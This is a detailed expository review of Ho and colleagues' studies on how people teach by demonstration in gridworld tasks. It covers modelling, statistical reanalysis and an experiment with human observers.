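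Loops follow from the same logic. Suppose the marker is twice as likely to step onto a tile if the tile is safe as if it is dangerous. Each step then doubles the odds that the tile is safe, so the observer's belief that it is safe rises from 1/2 to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9. With β at 10, those three steps add about 1.7, 1.3 and 0.9 points. If each step carries a one-point penalty, the teacher should step onto the tile twice and stop. If there is no penalty and no discounting, the teacher never has a reason to stop, because every loop still adds something.

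A loop also includes return moves, which mustn't suggest anything false. The best place for a loop is therefore the border between two safe colours. Moving from orange to purple is evidence that purple is safe, and moving back is evidence that orange is safe too. In the goal task, Ho and colleagues' 2016 model likewise predicts that teachers will sometimes go back and forth in a way that points towards the right goal, provided that extra moves carry almost no penalty.

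A player who chooses moves based only on the current square can't loop purposefully like this, because their move probabilities are the same on the fourth visit to orange as on the first. In the belief-planning model, the teacher's choice also depends on the observer's belief, which changes between visits, so the teacher can loop a few times and then leave for the goal.

However, the prediction of long loops rests on the doubtful assumption that the observer is literal. Both models have the teacher plan for an observer who treats each repetition as a fresh decision by a player who might have been making a mistake every time. A human watching the marker cross the same border for the fifth time has probably understood already, and a pragmatic observer, who knows the player is teaching, may need only one deliberate-looking touch. The models may therefore predict more repetition than such an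 observer needs.

### Risky jumps

In the jumper task, a teacher has two ways to show that the jumpers are strong. One is to jump repeatedly so the observer can count how often the marker moves two squares. The other is to try to jump over a red square, which a sensible player would do mainly if the jump were likely to work.

These correspond to the two factors in the observer's update. The observer learns from the result of the jump through *T*, the rule for where moves lead, and from the decision to jump through *P*(Doing), the probability that a doer would choose it. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues simulated one teacher who planned for an ordinary literal observer and another who planned for a "lesioned" observer, who learns only from results, not from choices.

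Some illustrative numbers show why the two teachers should behave differently. A strong jumper works three times in four and a weak one once in four, so a success triples the odds that the jumpers are strong and a failure cuts them to a third. Assume also that a doer would attempt a jump over red three times as often with strong jumpers as with weak ones, but would use a jumper with no red nearby equally often in both cases. For an observer who starts at 50%, the beliefs come out like this:

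| Jump by a teacher with strong jumpers | Belief in "strong" after success | After failure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No red nearby | 75% | 25% | 62.5% |
| Over red, observer reads choices | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Over red, observer counts results only | 75% | 25% | 62.5% |

The risk of landing on red lowers the teacher's score by an extra 2.5 points on average (a quarter of 10). If the observer learns from the teacher's choices, taking that risk raises the observer's belief by a further 17.5 percentage points, which is worthwhile once β is above about 14. In the experiment, a right answer from the partner was worth 100 points more than a wrong one, so β would be 100 for a partner who answered in proportion to their belief. If the observer only considers results, the teacher loses the 2.5 points without raising the observer's belief any further.

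After a failed jump over red, the observer who counts results thinks the jumpers are probably weak. The observer who reads choices stays at 50%, because in this example the failure and the willingness to take the risk cancel out exactly.

Ho and colleagues' simulations agree with this reasoning. Both simulated teachers jumped more often than a doer, but only the one planning for an observer who interprets its choices took risky jumps more often. If people in the Show group jumped more overall, that would therefore fit either account of how they think of their partner. More frequent risky jumps would be better evidence that they expect their partner to work out what they were trying to do.

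### Why an expert may be a poor teacher for a robot

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cooperative game between a person and a robot, performing the task as an expert would is also not in general the best way to teach it.

Their proof uses a small game in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot doesn't know. The person goes first and makes two items, in any combination. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Both score the total value of everything made.

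An expert who thinks only about their own two items makes two staples when θ is below 0.5, two paperclips when it is above 0.5, and one of each only when it is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this makes 90 staples if the expert makes two staples, and 50 of each item if the expert makes one of each.

But if θ is 0.49, the expert's two staples are worth 1.02 and the robot's 90 staples are worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 1, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. The person gives up 0.02 points and gains about 4.1 from the robot's better choice. With this robot, the person should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

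This argument is cleaner than any the gridworld models can provide, because it doesn't require choosing a value for β. The person cares about the robot's beliefs only because the robot will act on them, and the value of the lesson depends on how much the robot will produce. The coloured-tile task has the same structure in principle, since the partner's points on a new board count towards the teacher's bonus, but the gridworld models replace that future board with β, a fixed reward for correct belief.

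Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested the idea in a simulated navigation task. A robot moves around a grid where several overlapping patches determine the reward. It knows where the patches are, but not how good or bad each one is. For the first half of the game, a simulated person steers the robot from the middle of the map. The robot then infers the reward function, starts again from a random square and acts alone.

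The simulated expert aimed for the most reward. The simulated teacher gave up some reward to take a more representative path, with a mix of patches close to what someone following the true reward function would collect on average. One example map has two good areas. The expert heads for the better one, and the robot learns where that is but little else. The teacher visits both, and the robot gets a much more accurate picture of the map.

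With both 3 and 10 patches, the robot learned a more accurate reward function from the teacher's demonstrations than from the expert's, and it lost less reward when it acted alone. The robot was a literal observer, meaning that it did not interpret the demonstrations as teaching. The person was also simulated, by a program that used a model of how the robot would learn, so the simulation shows how much good teaching could help but does not show whether people teach this way.

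The robot's performance also depended on how careful it expected the person to be, and was best when it expected moderate care. A robot that expects random moves can't learn anything from a path. If it expects perfection, it can't distinguish between the many reward functions that can make the same path optimal, so the teacher has fewer ways to show which one is correct.

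## Measuring how people's paths changed

### The last step into the goal

In the goal task, people in the Show group took the clearer route about 61% of the time, compared with 35% in the Do group. Ho and colleagues judged each path by its last step. A path counted as clear if it entered & from the left when the reward was there, or % from above when the reward was there. Each of these two goals came up three times, so a participant could score from 0 to 3 on each. The Show group averaged 1.82 per goal and the Do group 1.05.

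Ho and colleagues tested the gap with an analysis of variance, which compares the difference between groups with the variation within them, and found F(1,57) = 16.17, p < .001. With two groups, the square root of F is the size of the gap in standard errors, so the averages are about four standard errors apart. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 38 percentage points.

Cohen's *d* is a better guide to how much behaviour changed than a standard error, which shrinks as more people take part. It is the difference between the Show and Do groups' mean scores divided by the standard deviation among people in the same group, and here it is about 1. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen Show participant would score higher than a randomly chosen Do participant about three times in four.

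People in both groups took the clear route more often to goal % (1.73 out of 3) than to goal & (1.15 out of 3). The reported figures also suggest that people who scored high on one goal tended to score low on the other. The standard errors for the two goals are consistent with the test of the difference between them only if the two scores have a negative correlation of around −0.3.

A habit of making moves in a certain order would explain this. Someone who always makes the sideways moves last enters & from the left, which counts as clear, but never enters % from above, which also counts as clear. Someone with the opposite habit does the reverse. Using only one of the two goals would make it hard to tell teaching from habit, and averaging over both removes much of this problem.

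The last step is also a crude summary of a path. A marker that goes right, then up, then right into & counts as taking the clear route, even though its first move suited # equally well. Also recording the first move would show whether people make their goal clear early, when a partner still has something to learn.

The model predicts no difference between the groups for the third goal, #. But when Ho and colleagues looked at the drawn paths, more of the Show group seemed to swerve on the way to it. They then counted the rounds in which a path changed direction more than once. The Show group averaged 0.83 such rounds out of 3 (28%) and the Do group 0.26 (9%), a significant difference (t(44.2) = 2.18, p = .03, *d* about 0.6).

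Ho and colleagues suggest that people swerved to signal that they were heading "directly" for the goal. This is possible, but they came up with the explanation after noticing the pattern. They also tested the pattern on the same paths where they noticed it, so p = .03 is weaker evidence than it appears. If people do swerve when told to show something, that counts against the model, which doesn't predict it.

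The swerves also seem to come from a few people. On a scale from 0 to 3, the Show group averaged 0.83, and the test result implies a standard deviation of about 1.2. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is about 1.3, which would occur if roughly a quarter of the group swerved every time and the rest never did.

### Variety, colour and loops

In the coloured-tile task, the lesson can't be judged from the last step alone, so Ho and colleagues used three measures. The first was the entropy of each participant's visits to coloured tiles in each round, which is higher when the visits are spread more evenly over more colours. The second was the share of visits that were to coloured tiles, counted from when the participant first reached one. The third was how often participants returned to a square they had already visited.

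Entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where *p_c* is the fraction of the coloured-tile visits that were to colour *c*. On the eight-square board from the introduction, suppose the marker steps up onto orange, comes back down and walks to the goal. All of its coloured visits are to orange, so *p* is 1 for orange and the entropy is 0. If it crosses orange and then purple, each fraction is ½ and the entropy is −(½ × −1) − (½ × −1) = 1. Equal visits to three colours would give 1.58.

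Here is how four paths on that board score on all three measures. The share includes the first coloured square but not the goal.

| Path | Entropy | Share on colours | Revisited squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight along the bottom row | No coloured visits | No coloured visits | 0 |
| Up to orange, back down, on to the goal | 0 | 1 in 3 | 1 |
| Over orange and purple | 1 | 2 in 3 | 0 |
| Orange, purple, orange, purple, then the goal | 1 | 4 in 5 | 2 |

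The Show group scored higher on all three:

| Measure | Do | Show | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of colours visited | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| Share of visits on coloured tiles | 82% | 87% | 0.8 |
| Revisited squares | 0.10 | 1.38 | 0.7 or 1.5 |

The entropy gap of 0.11 is modest. It is about what would result if each Show participant crossed two colours instead of one in just one more of the eight rounds than a Do participant did. Many Do paths must already have crossed more than one colour.

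The gap in the share of coloured visits is small too. Of the squares that people entered after first reaching a colour, 87% were coloured in the Show group and 82% in the Do group. The *d* is still 0.8 because people in the same group differed little, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. With 29 people in each group, these values of *d* are rough, and a *d* of 0.8 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 1.4.

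Revisits to squares changed the most. Ho and colleagues don't give the unit for their averages, but it is probably revisits per round. If so, Do participants returned to a square about once every ten rounds, while Show participants averaged more than one revisit per round. Over the eight rounds, that comes to about one revisit for a Do participant and 11 for a Show participant.

The three measures all describe the same paths, so they aren't independent confirmations. Crossing a second colour raises the entropy and the share of coloured visits, and looping between two colours raises that share and the number of revisits.

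Each measure also leaves out something important about the lesson. Entropy ignores order, so a path that goes orange, purple, orange, purple scores the same as one that goes orange, orange, purple, purple, although the first crosses the border three times and the second only once. Entropy also ignores length, so a path that visits each of two colours ten times scores the same as one that visits each once.

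Counting revisits doesn't distinguish a loop meant to teach from a retreat or a mistake. In the table of sample paths, the marker that steps back down from orange gets a revisit for returning to a white square. Ho and colleagues describe the Show group as looping at the borders between safe colours, but the count alone doesn't establish where the loops were. In 2018, they illustrated a round in which only orange was dangerous and one teacher repeated particular moves in a particular order. A revisit count records how many times that teacher came back, but not the order of the moves.

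An average also doesn't show which people are looping. The Show group's 1.38 could come from everyone revisiting one or two squares per round, or from five people making eight revisits per round and the other 24 making none. These would be very different findings about how people teach, and a histogram with one value per person would distinguish them.

### Equal points and free detours

Ho and colleagues found no difference between the two groups in the points they won on the coloured tiles. Extra steps were free, so the score is just a count of steps onto dangerous colours. The result therefore doesn't show that people can teach without doing the task any worse.

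Entropy treats safe and dangerous colours alike, so the Show group could have had higher entropy by stepping on more dangerous tiles. The matching points make this unlikely, so the extra variety probably came mainly from safe colours. Reporting the number of moves alongside the points would have shown how much longer the teaching paths were.

### The same paths analysed again

In 2021 Ho and colleagues reanalysed the paths of the same 58 people with mixed-effects regressions, which give each person and each reward function its own baseline. The separate baselines matter because eight rounds from one person who habitually loops are less informative than one round from each of eight people, and because some combinations of safe colours lead to more coloured steps than others whatever the instructions.

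The Show group again had higher entropy, by 0.16, and a larger proportion of the tiles they visited were coloured. The coefficient for the proportion was 2.59 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.47 (p < .0001). The odds that a visited tile was coloured were therefore about 13 times as high (e^2.59) in the Show group, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 33.

An odds multiplier of 13 applies to the odds that a visit is to a coloured square, not to the number of coloured squares visited. If a typical Do participant made half of their visits to coloured squares, the odds would be 1 to 1, and multiplying them by 13 would give 13 to 1, or 93% of visits. The multiplier is still much larger than in the 2016 result, where going from 82% to 87% multiplies the odds by about 1.5.

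The 2016 and 2021 results probably differ partly because the two analyses measure different things. The 2016 share starts at the first coloured tile, so it leaves out any white squares before that point and any rounds in which participants avoided colours altogether. The 2021 proportion covers the whole path. A mixed logistic model also estimates the multiplier for a given person and reward function, which is usually larger than the multiplier calculated from group averages when people or rounds vary a lot. The 13 is therefore unsuitable for calculating the sample size of a new study that uses the 2016 measure, and vice versa.

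### Numbers that don't fit together

Some of the figures in the 2016 paper can't all be right as printed, or at least can't all mean what they seem to mean. The clearest case is the number of revisits. Ho and colleagues give averages of 1.38 and 0.10, with standard errors of 0.22 and 0.03. The standard error of the difference should therefore be

$$\sqrt{0.22^2 + 0.03^2} \approx 0.22$$

and t should be 1.28 / 0.22, or about 5.8. The paper has t(28.3) = −2.82. The minus sign is harmless, since it only means that they subtracted Show from Do, but the size is half what it should be.

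The standard errors and the t-test would be consistent if the standard errors treat each of the 232 rounds per group as a separate data point, while the t-test uses one average for each of the 29 people. When a few people loop in round after round, treating rounds as separate makes the average look more precise than it is. Under this explanation, *d* is about 0.7 and the standard deviation between people in the Show group is about 2.4. This implies that a few people looped a great deal, because the count averages 1.38 and can't go below zero. If the standard errors do refer to people, *d* is about 1.5. The Show group looped more either way, but 0.7 is the safer value for choosing a sample size.

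The test of points won has a smaller problem. The paper gives t(46.2) = .026 and p = .80, but a t of .026 corresponds to a p of about .98. A t of .26 would give .80, so the reported t probably has an extra zero. Neither value is evidence of a difference between the groups' averages. However, the degrees of freedom (46.2) imply that one group's points were about 1.6 times as spread out as the other's, since in this kind of test they fall below 56 when one group varies more than the other. Equal averages therefore wouldn't mean that the two groups scored alike.

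The entropy figures are harder to reconcile because neither the 2016 nor the 2021 paper gives the base of the logarithm. A gap of 0.11 with natural logarithms becomes 0.16 with base 2, so the two papers may well report the same result in different units.

However, the Show group's 0.50 is higher than expected if the figures are in natural units. Only four of the eight reward functions have more than one safe colour, so a player who never stepped on a dangerous tile and split their visits evenly between the safe colours would average at most 0.40 over the eight rounds, if rounds with no more than one colour score 0. The 2016 figures may be in base 2, where the limit is 0.57, or Ho and colleagues may have left out rounds without any coloured visits. People may also have stepped on dangerous tiles more than expected. Checking the raw paths would settle this in a few minutes, and a new study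 can avoid the problem by stating the base and how it scores a path that touches no colours.

### Jumps and risky jumps

In the jumper task, Ho and colleagues counted a move as a jump if it had any chance of carrying the marker two squares, even if it didn't. The Show group made 0.71 more jumps per round than the Do group, with a standard error of 0.14 (p < .0001). Over 16 rounds, that is about 11 more jumps per person, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 16. The effect size, *d*, is a little over 1.

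The extra jumps are stronger evidence of willingness to teach than the loops on coloured tiles, because here people lost a point for every move. Some of those jumps may not have lowered their scores, though, since on some grids the quickest way to the goal used the jumpers.

A jump counted as risky if it had any chance of landing on red. The odds that a jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high in the Show group as in the Do group, with a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 4.3 (coefficient 0.98, standard error 0.24, p < .0001). If 20% of a typical Do participant's jumps were risky, the figure for a typical Show participant would be about 40%.

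A larger proportion of the Show group's jumps were risky, so the increase in risky jumps isn't just a by-product of jumping more. Making more jumps of the same kinds would have left that proportion unchanged. The shift toward risky jumps fits a teacher who expects the partner to infer something from the choice to take one.

However, the definition of a risky jump combines two moves that suggest opposite beliefs about the jumpers' strength. A player who tries to jump over a red square probably believes that the jumpers are strong. A player who moves toward a white square with a red square just beyond it probably believes that they are weak, because strong jumpers would usually land the marker on the red square and weak ones usually wouldn't.

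Both moves count as risky, but each can teach only if it matches the truth. A Show participant with strong jumpers who keeps making the second kind of move is giving the partner the wrong idea, yet those moves still count as successes in the overall total. Counting risky jumps that point towards the right answer separately from those that point away from it would fix this without new data.

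## Testing whether the changes are teaching or only noise

The Show group visited more colours, looped more and took more risky jumps, but a player who moved more randomly would do some of this too. One reviewer of Ho and colleagues' 2016 paper asked whether a model of an ordinary points-seeking player with a noisier softmax rule would fit the Show paths just as well as the teaching model, and suggested using it as the null hypothesis.

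There are at least three explanations that compete with planned teaching. Show participants might be more random, they might be trying harder to do the task well, or they might be following a simple rule such as "touch every safe colour, then finish". These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Steps onto dangerous colours | Revisited squares | If every route crosses one orange tile, and orange is safe |
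|---|---|---|---|
| More randomness | More | More, all over the board | Crosses it and moves on |
| More effort | Fewer | Fewer | Crosses it and moves on |
| "Touch every safe colour" | Few | Few | Crosses it and counts orange as done |
| Planning over the partner's beliefs | Few | More, where they teach something | Also visits an orange tile that was avoidable |

On the eight-square board from the introduction, a player with λ at 1 who is on the white square to the right of START steps up onto orange 13% of the time if orange is safe and 2% if it is dangerous. Raising λ to 4 makes the player noisier, and the figures rise to 28% and 19%. Steps onto the safe colour become about twice as frequent, but steps onto the dangerous one become nearly ten times as frequent. Noise alone should therefore have lowered the Show group's score on the coloured tiles, but Ho and colleagues found no difference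 in that score.

Extra effort doesn't explain the changes well either, because it should reduce wasted steps, but the Show group revisited far more squares than the Do group.

The simple rule is much harder to reject. On the eight-square board, a person following it crosses orange and purple if both are safe, crosses only the safe one if one is dangerous, and goes straight to the goal if both are dangerous. A teacher who plans over the partner's beliefs, and gives those beliefs enough weight, does much the same apart from repeated visits.

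The forced orange tile in the last column would distinguish people who follow the rule from people who think about their partner's beliefs. Everyone has to cross that tile, so the partner can't learn from the crossing whether orange is safe. A person following the rule has now touched orange and can move on, but a person thinking about the partner's beliefs still has to teach whether orange is safe.

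### From raw probabilities to a likelihood ratio

In their first comparison, in 2016, Ho and colleagues used the trajectory model. The doing model predicted the Do group's coloured-tile paths better than the Show group's, and the trajectory model predicted the Show group's better. One reviewer of the paper pointed out that most of the fit values were tiny and that the overall difference between the groups was only about 0.02, and asked how much the results depended on setting α to 1.5. Another questioned averaging probabilities that differed by more than a factor of ten between reward functions.

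The objection to averaging is serious, because the model with the higher average can be the one that explains a person's paths worse. Suppose model A assigns a person's paths in two rounds probabilities of 0.60 and 0.0001, while model B assigns them 0.50 and 0.01. Model A has the higher average (0.30 against 0.26). But the probability of both paths together is the product, 0.00006 under A and 0.005 under B, so the paths are about 80 times more probable under B. An average of raw probabilities mostly reflects the short, predictable paths, which come from the rounds where a teacher does the least teaching.

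In the later papers Ho and colleagues used a likelihood-ratio test, which avoids this problem by adding logarithms. The likelihood of a set of parameters is the probability that they give to exactly the moves the person made. The experimenter finds the best-fitting parameters for each model and calculates

$$\text{LR} = 2\,\big[\ln L_{\text{teaching}} - \ln L_{\text{doing}}\big]$$

The two models are nested: when the teaching weight β is 0, the belief-planning model describes a player who only wants points. The belief-planning model can therefore never fit worse, and it will usually fit slightly better by luck. In the standard theory, if the extra parameters do nothing, LR follows a chi-squared distribution whose average is the number of extra parameters (its degrees of freedom). If the belief-planning model makes someone's moves five times as probable, LR is 2 × ln 5, or 3.2, which is about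 what luck would give with three extra parameters.

This test deals with the reviewer's objection because the experimenter also fits the noise in the doing-only model. If Show participants are merely sloppier, a higher softmax temperature or rate of random moves will describe their behavior, and adding the teaching weight will improve the fit little.

### The 2018 and 2021 fits

In 2018, Ho and colleagues fitted the belief-planning model separately to each person's path in each round, then ran one test per reward function. The tests rejected the doing-only model for seven of the eight reward functions in the Show group and one of the eight in the Do group. Eight tests at the 5% level have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the one rejection in the Do group isn't surprising.

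The seven failures in the Show group are more impressive, but the threshold may be too low. Ho and colleagues turned off teaching by setting the model's observer to expect almost random moves, which makes every move uninformative. They counted this as removing one parameter per person, which gives a threshold of about 42.6. But the discount factor also has no effect when a player moves almost randomly, so the change removes two parameters and the threshold should be about 76.8. Some of the seven might not exceed it. Ho and colleagues also fitted four parameters to each path separately, which is a lot to estimate when a path may have only a few moves.

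In 2021, Ho and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all of a person's rounds, which gives the parameters much more data to explain. They also added the jumper task. (The last two columns of this table are calculated from their totals.)

| Task and group | People | Total LR | LR per person | How much more probable the teaching model makes a typical person's moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured tiles, Do | 29 | 100.78 | 3.5 | 6 times |
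| Coloured tiles, Show | 29 | 391.60 | 13.5 | 850 times |
| Jumpers, Do | 39 | 174.27 | 4.5 | 9 times |
| Jumpers, Show | 41 | 1328.24 | 32.4 | 11 million times |

In the coloured-tiles task, the doing-only model was adequate for the Do group (χ²(87) = 100.78, p = .15) but not for the Show group (p < 10⁻³⁹). In the jumper task, it was inadequate for both groups, but much more so for the Show group.

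LR varied a lot from person to person within each group. In the coloured-tile Do group its standard deviation was 4.63, nearly twice the 2.45 expected by chance with three extra parameters, so the teaching model may have captured something real in a few of those people. In the Show group the standard deviation was 8.78. If the values are roughly bell-shaped, about a quarter of that group would fall below 7.8, the usual threshold for one person, and we couldn't confidently call those people teachers from this test.

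Ho and colleagues also ran a permutation test, which doesn't rely on the chi-squared distribution. They shuffled the Do and Show labels among the participants 10,000 times, each time recalculating the difference in average LR between the two groups. In both tasks, none of the shuffled differences was as large as the real one. This is the best evidence in these fits that the instruction changed something other than the amount of noise.

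Another of their analyses also suggests that the changes are teaching and not only noise. They built a program that uses a person's path to update the probability that the person is teaching rather than just doing the task. This probability was higher for the Show paths than for the Do paths, by 9 percentage points for coloured tiles and 17 for jumpers. There is no obvious reason why noise would produce these differences, though they are too small to classify individual people reliably.

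### Three extra parameters or four

In the 2021 paper, the full model has three more parameters per person than the points-only model according to the main text, but four more according to the supplement. The full model has seven: the teaching weight, three parameters for how the demonstrator plans, and three for how the observer thinks a doer plans. Each set of three has a discount factor, a softmax temperature and a rate of random moves. The points-only model has only the demonstrator's three, so four is the natural count.

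Whether the test counts three or four parameters per person doesn't matter for the Show groups, whose totals are very large either way, but it decides the result for the jumper Do group. With three, that group's total of 174.27 gives a p of about .0005 (the paper prints p < .0001). With four, p is about .15, and the test no longer supports the finding that people in the Do group were partly teaching.

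Neither p-value is exact. The teaching weight can't go below zero, and at zero the three observer parameters have no effect on the moves. Both facts violate the assumptions behind the chi-squared distribution. It would be better to simulate many doing-only players, fit both models to them and see how large LR gets by chance.

Seven parameters are also a lot to fit to eight coloured-tile rounds. The Bayesian information criterion, a common and stricter way to compare models, penalises each extra parameter by the natural logarithm of the number of observations. If a participant makes 80 moves, four extra parameters must raise LR by 4 × ln 80, or about 17.5, to be worth including. The average in the coloured-tile Show group was 13.5, so the criterion would favour the simpler model for many individual Show participants, even though the group clearly differs from the Do group. The jumper average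 of 32.4 would easily exceed the threshold, even with 160 moves.

### How much weight people gave to the partner's beliefs

The fitted parameters give an estimate of how much each group cared about informing an observer. These are the averages, with standard errors in brackets:

| Parameter | Tiles, Do | Tiles, Show | Jumpers, Do | Jumpers, Show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching weight β | 2.55 (0.74) | 5.31 (1.35) | 1.49 (0.33) | 5.68 (0.78) |
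| Demonstrator's rate of random moves | 4% (1) | 5% (1) | 3% (1) | 18% (2) |
| Demonstrator's softmax temperature | 0.15 (0.03) | 0.22 (0.04) | 0.05 (0.01) | 0.08 (0.01) |
| Temperature the observer expects | 2.20 (0.25) | 1.64 (0.25) | 0.83 (0.27) | 1.11 (0.28) |

The Show group had a higher teaching weight (β) in both tasks, but the evidence is much stronger for jumpers (Z = −5.04, p < .0001) than for coloured tiles (Z = −2.11, p < .05). The coloured-tile weights also vary widely. In the Show group, the standard error implies a standard deviation of about 7.3, which is larger than the average. Since β could only range from 0 to 25, many participants must have had low weights while a few had very high ones.

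The Do group had nobody to teach, yet its weight, β, was above zero. The reason is probably partly statistical. Since β can't be negative, errors in estimating it can't cancel out around zero, so the average will be positive even if nobody is teaching. A high β can also mean very little if, in the same fit, the observer barely learns from each move. These explanations may be enough for coloured tiles, since the doing-only model was adequate for the Do group.

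The changes may also have psychological explanations. People may have picked up a habit of stepping on coloured tiles during training, or found jumping more fun than walking. Some may have changed their paths because they assumed the experimenter was watching. The model would assign all of these people a positive teaching weight, although only the last group would be communicating. So β measures how much a path resembles teaching, not necessarily how much the person wanted to teach.

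Comparing β between the two tasks is also risky, because the units may differ. Ho and colleagues set β to 5 in their jumper simulations "to be commensurate with the goal reward", and the goal was worth 50 points to participants. This suggests that the jumper model's units are tens of points. If so, the Show group's β of 5.68 corresponds to about 57 points, a little over half of the 100-point difference between a right and a wrong answer from the partner. If the units are single points, people gave the partner's answer only about 6% of the weight it had in their pay.

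In the jumper task, the rate of random moves was 3% for the Do group and 18% for the Show group. The Show group's rate was this high even in the model that Ho and colleagues found described it best, which already allowed for teaching. Either people were sloppier when they were teaching, or they were teaching in ways that the model doesn't predict, so those moves were counted as noise. The reviewer's suspicion was partly right about this task, because the Show paths were noisier, but noise wasn't the only change.

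In the coloured-tile task, the observer that best explained the Show group's behaviour expected a player with a temperature of 1.64, about seven times the participants' own 0.22. Taken literally, this result means that people repeated themselves because they were teaching someone who thought them much more careless than they were. But the model has no other good way to explain loops, so the fit would produce the same high temperature if people looped for emphasis, as a speaker might repeat a word.

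In the coloured-tile Show group, people with higher teaching weights also tended to have fits in which the observer learned more from each move (r = .50, p < .01). The correlation in the Do group was weaker and not significant (r = .27, p = .16). Ho and colleagues take this as further support, interpreting it as a link, specific to showing, between wanting to teach and having a useful model of the observer. However, with 29 people in each group, the two correlations don't differ significantly (p is about .33).

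### Risky jumps and an observer who ignores intentions

The jumper task allows a more demanding test because it compares two kinds of teacher instead of a teacher and a non-teacher. In the simulations, the teacher whose observer reads intentions took more risky jumps than a doer, but the teacher whose observer just counts results did not.

Ho and colleagues tested this with two logistic regressions on whether each jump in both groups was risky. For every grid, with strong and with weak jumpers, they used the simulations to predict what share of jumps would be risky. The first regression used only the predictions from the teacher whose observer ignores intentions. The second added the predictions from the other teacher, to test whether they helped explain people's risky jumps. Each participant and each grid again had its own baseline.

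Ho and colleagues conclude that only the full model, with an observer who infers intentions, predicts how people acted. This result supports teaching more strongly than the likelihood ratios do, because the simulations used fixed parameters and so the model couldn't adapt to each participant. Also, a general increase in noise or in willingness to jump wouldn't by itself lead people to take risks on the particular grids where doing so informs the observer.

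One weakness of the test is that it pools the Do and Show groups, and the Show group took more risky jumps overall. If the full model's predictions are higher for Show rounds, they could improve the fit just by capturing that overall gap. Running the regressions on the Show group alone would test whether people took risks where the model predicts. People could also produce the predicted pattern by following a rule such as "if the jumpers are strong, jump over something red", without working out what the partner would conclude.

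The argument assumes that observers learn from risk-taking, and there is independent reason to think they might. In *Risky Behavior Implies Privileged Information*, Richardson and Jara-Ettinger (2019) point out that the same action can be risky for someone who knows little and safe for someone who knows more. An observer who assumes that people act sensibly may therefore conclude that someone taking an apparent risk knows something the observer doesn't.

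### Planning or a rule of thumb

Ho and colleagues did not fit a simple rule as an alternative model. Their tests compare belief planning with a player who ignores the observer, so the play of anyone who follows "touch every safe colour" will usually count as evidence for belief planning. The permutation test has the same limitation. It shows that the groups differ in how well the teaching model describes them, but a rule that only the Show group follows would also produce that difference.

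Ho and colleagues describe their account as computational-level, the vision scientist David Marr's term for a theory of what problem people are solving rather than how they solve it. They leave open which strategy people use to get close to the best solution. On this reading, a good rule of thumb lets people teach well with little effort, and the model explains why the rule works. But on unfamiliar boards, a planner would adapt to the forced orange tile or to a detour that greatly reduces the reward, while a person with a fixed rule would carry on as before.

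Harootonian, Niv and colleagues (2024) later made the missing comparison between planning and simple rules, using another task. In *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching*, they report that people use both when they teach, and adapt how they think to avoid mental effort. If this carries over to gridworlds, some of the Show group probably planned and others followed rules, and individuals may have switched between the two as the rounds went on.

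In the same line of research, *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compare explanations of a teacher's choices. It gives language models a task from the researchers' work on human teachers. The teacher sees a learner's path through a network of one-way links with rewards, and reveals one link to help the learner find a better path. The researchers fit several kinds of model to the choices and compare them on equal terms, including a teacher who infers which links the learner doesn't know about, weaker versions of that teacher, and simple rules based on reward.

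In *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners' beliefs*, Vélez, Chen and colleagues scanned the brains of 28 people as they chose examples to help learners answer multiple-choice questions. They found that brain regions involved in thinking about other minds represented what the learner believed. This makes it more plausible that gridworld teachers keep track of an observer's beliefs. But choosing an example is a single decision, while a gridworld teacher has to plan a sequence of moves and may rely more on shortcuts.

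Ho and colleagues have published their gridworld data and code, so researchers could use them to run the missing comparison. A rule such as "visit each safe colour once by the shortest route, then finish" needs only one parameter, an error rate, to give every path a probability. Researchers could fit the rule and the belief-planning model to seven of a person's coloured-tile rounds, then use each to predict the eighth. This would be a fair test because extra parameters don't help a model predict a path it wasn't fitted to. If the rule predicted the eighth path as well as belief planning did, the loops would be the main remaining evidence for planning in this task, and a second rule about repeating yourself might explain those too.

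## Testing whether human observers learn more

The Show group's detours are useful only if observers learn more from them. Ho and colleagues tested this in 2018 by replaying the recorded coloured-tile rounds to new people on Mechanical Turk and asking them which colours were safe. Some observers saw a Do demonstration and others a Show demonstration. Half of each group also read that their partner "knows that you are watching and is trying to show you" the safe and dangerous colours. The other half read nothing about teaching.

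| | No hint | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| Do demonstration | Ordinary play | Ordinary play that the observer takes for a lesson |
| Show demonstration | A lesson that the observer has to recognise alone | A lesson that the observer takes for a lesson |

Comparing the rows tests whether teachers provide better evidence, and comparing the columns tests whether people learn more from the same evidence when they believe it's a lesson. A study with only the top-left and bottom-right cells would probably find a difference, but it wouldn't show whether the evidence or the belief had caused it. The full design also shows whether the hint helps more with Show demonstrations, where it is true, than with Do demonstrations, where it is false.

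One weakness is that the group without the hint could have assumed that the partner was teaching. Telling that group "your partner is playing for points and doesn't know about you" would have sharpened the contrast.

### One demonstration, three colours

The 58 demonstrators had each played eight rounds, which gave 464 demonstrations. Two people watched each one with the hint and two without, so the design called for 1,856 observers. Each observer saw one demonstration, judged whether orange, purple and cyan were safe or dangerous, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They earned 10 cents plus a bonus that started at 15 cents, rose by 5 cents for each correct answer and fell by 5 cents for each wrong one. Three correct answers therefore earned only 15 cents more than guessing did on average.

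Show demonstrations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.5 (coefficient 0.40, standard error 0.11, p < .001). The hint multiplied them by 1.14 (coefficient 0.13, standard error 0.07, p < .05).

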